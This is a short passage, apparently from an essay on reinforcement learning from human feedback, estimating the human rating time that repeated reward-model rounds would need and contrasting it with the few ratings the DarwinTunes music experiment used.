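The main drawback of repeated rounds is the human time they take. If every round needs as many comparisons as Gao and colleagues' main experiments, four rounds take 360,000 comparisons, or 6,000 hours of work at a minute each. Later rounds may need fewer, because the old comparisons still help. Even so, raters see only a sample of the policy's outputs, and between rounds the policy trains against a frozen reward model. DarwinTunes worked with about 34 ratings per generation because they were used only to select ten loops out of 20, while a reward model has to score every output until the next round of votes.
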